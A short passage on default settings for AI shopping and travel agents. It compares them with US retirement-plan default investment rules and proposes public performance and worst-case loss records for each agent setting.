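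For new default investments, this protection covers funds that simply preserve savings for only the first 120 days. The regulators rejected the kind of permanent default that Madrian and Shea had studied because investing very cautiously for decades is also a serious risk to a saver. This is a good reason not to assume the most cautious default is always the safest, but it applies less to shopping, where refusing one unknown seller costs an average of $40 and doesn't affect the next purchase.

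American retirement plans must also show how their funds have performed over one, five and ten years, next to a market index and in a form that is easy to compare. Clatterbuck and colleagues suggest similar records for each setting of an AI travel agent, such as the share of flights missed and the average time spent in airports. For a shopping agent, averages would hide the danger to poorer users, so the developer should also publish how large the worst losses were and how often they happened.
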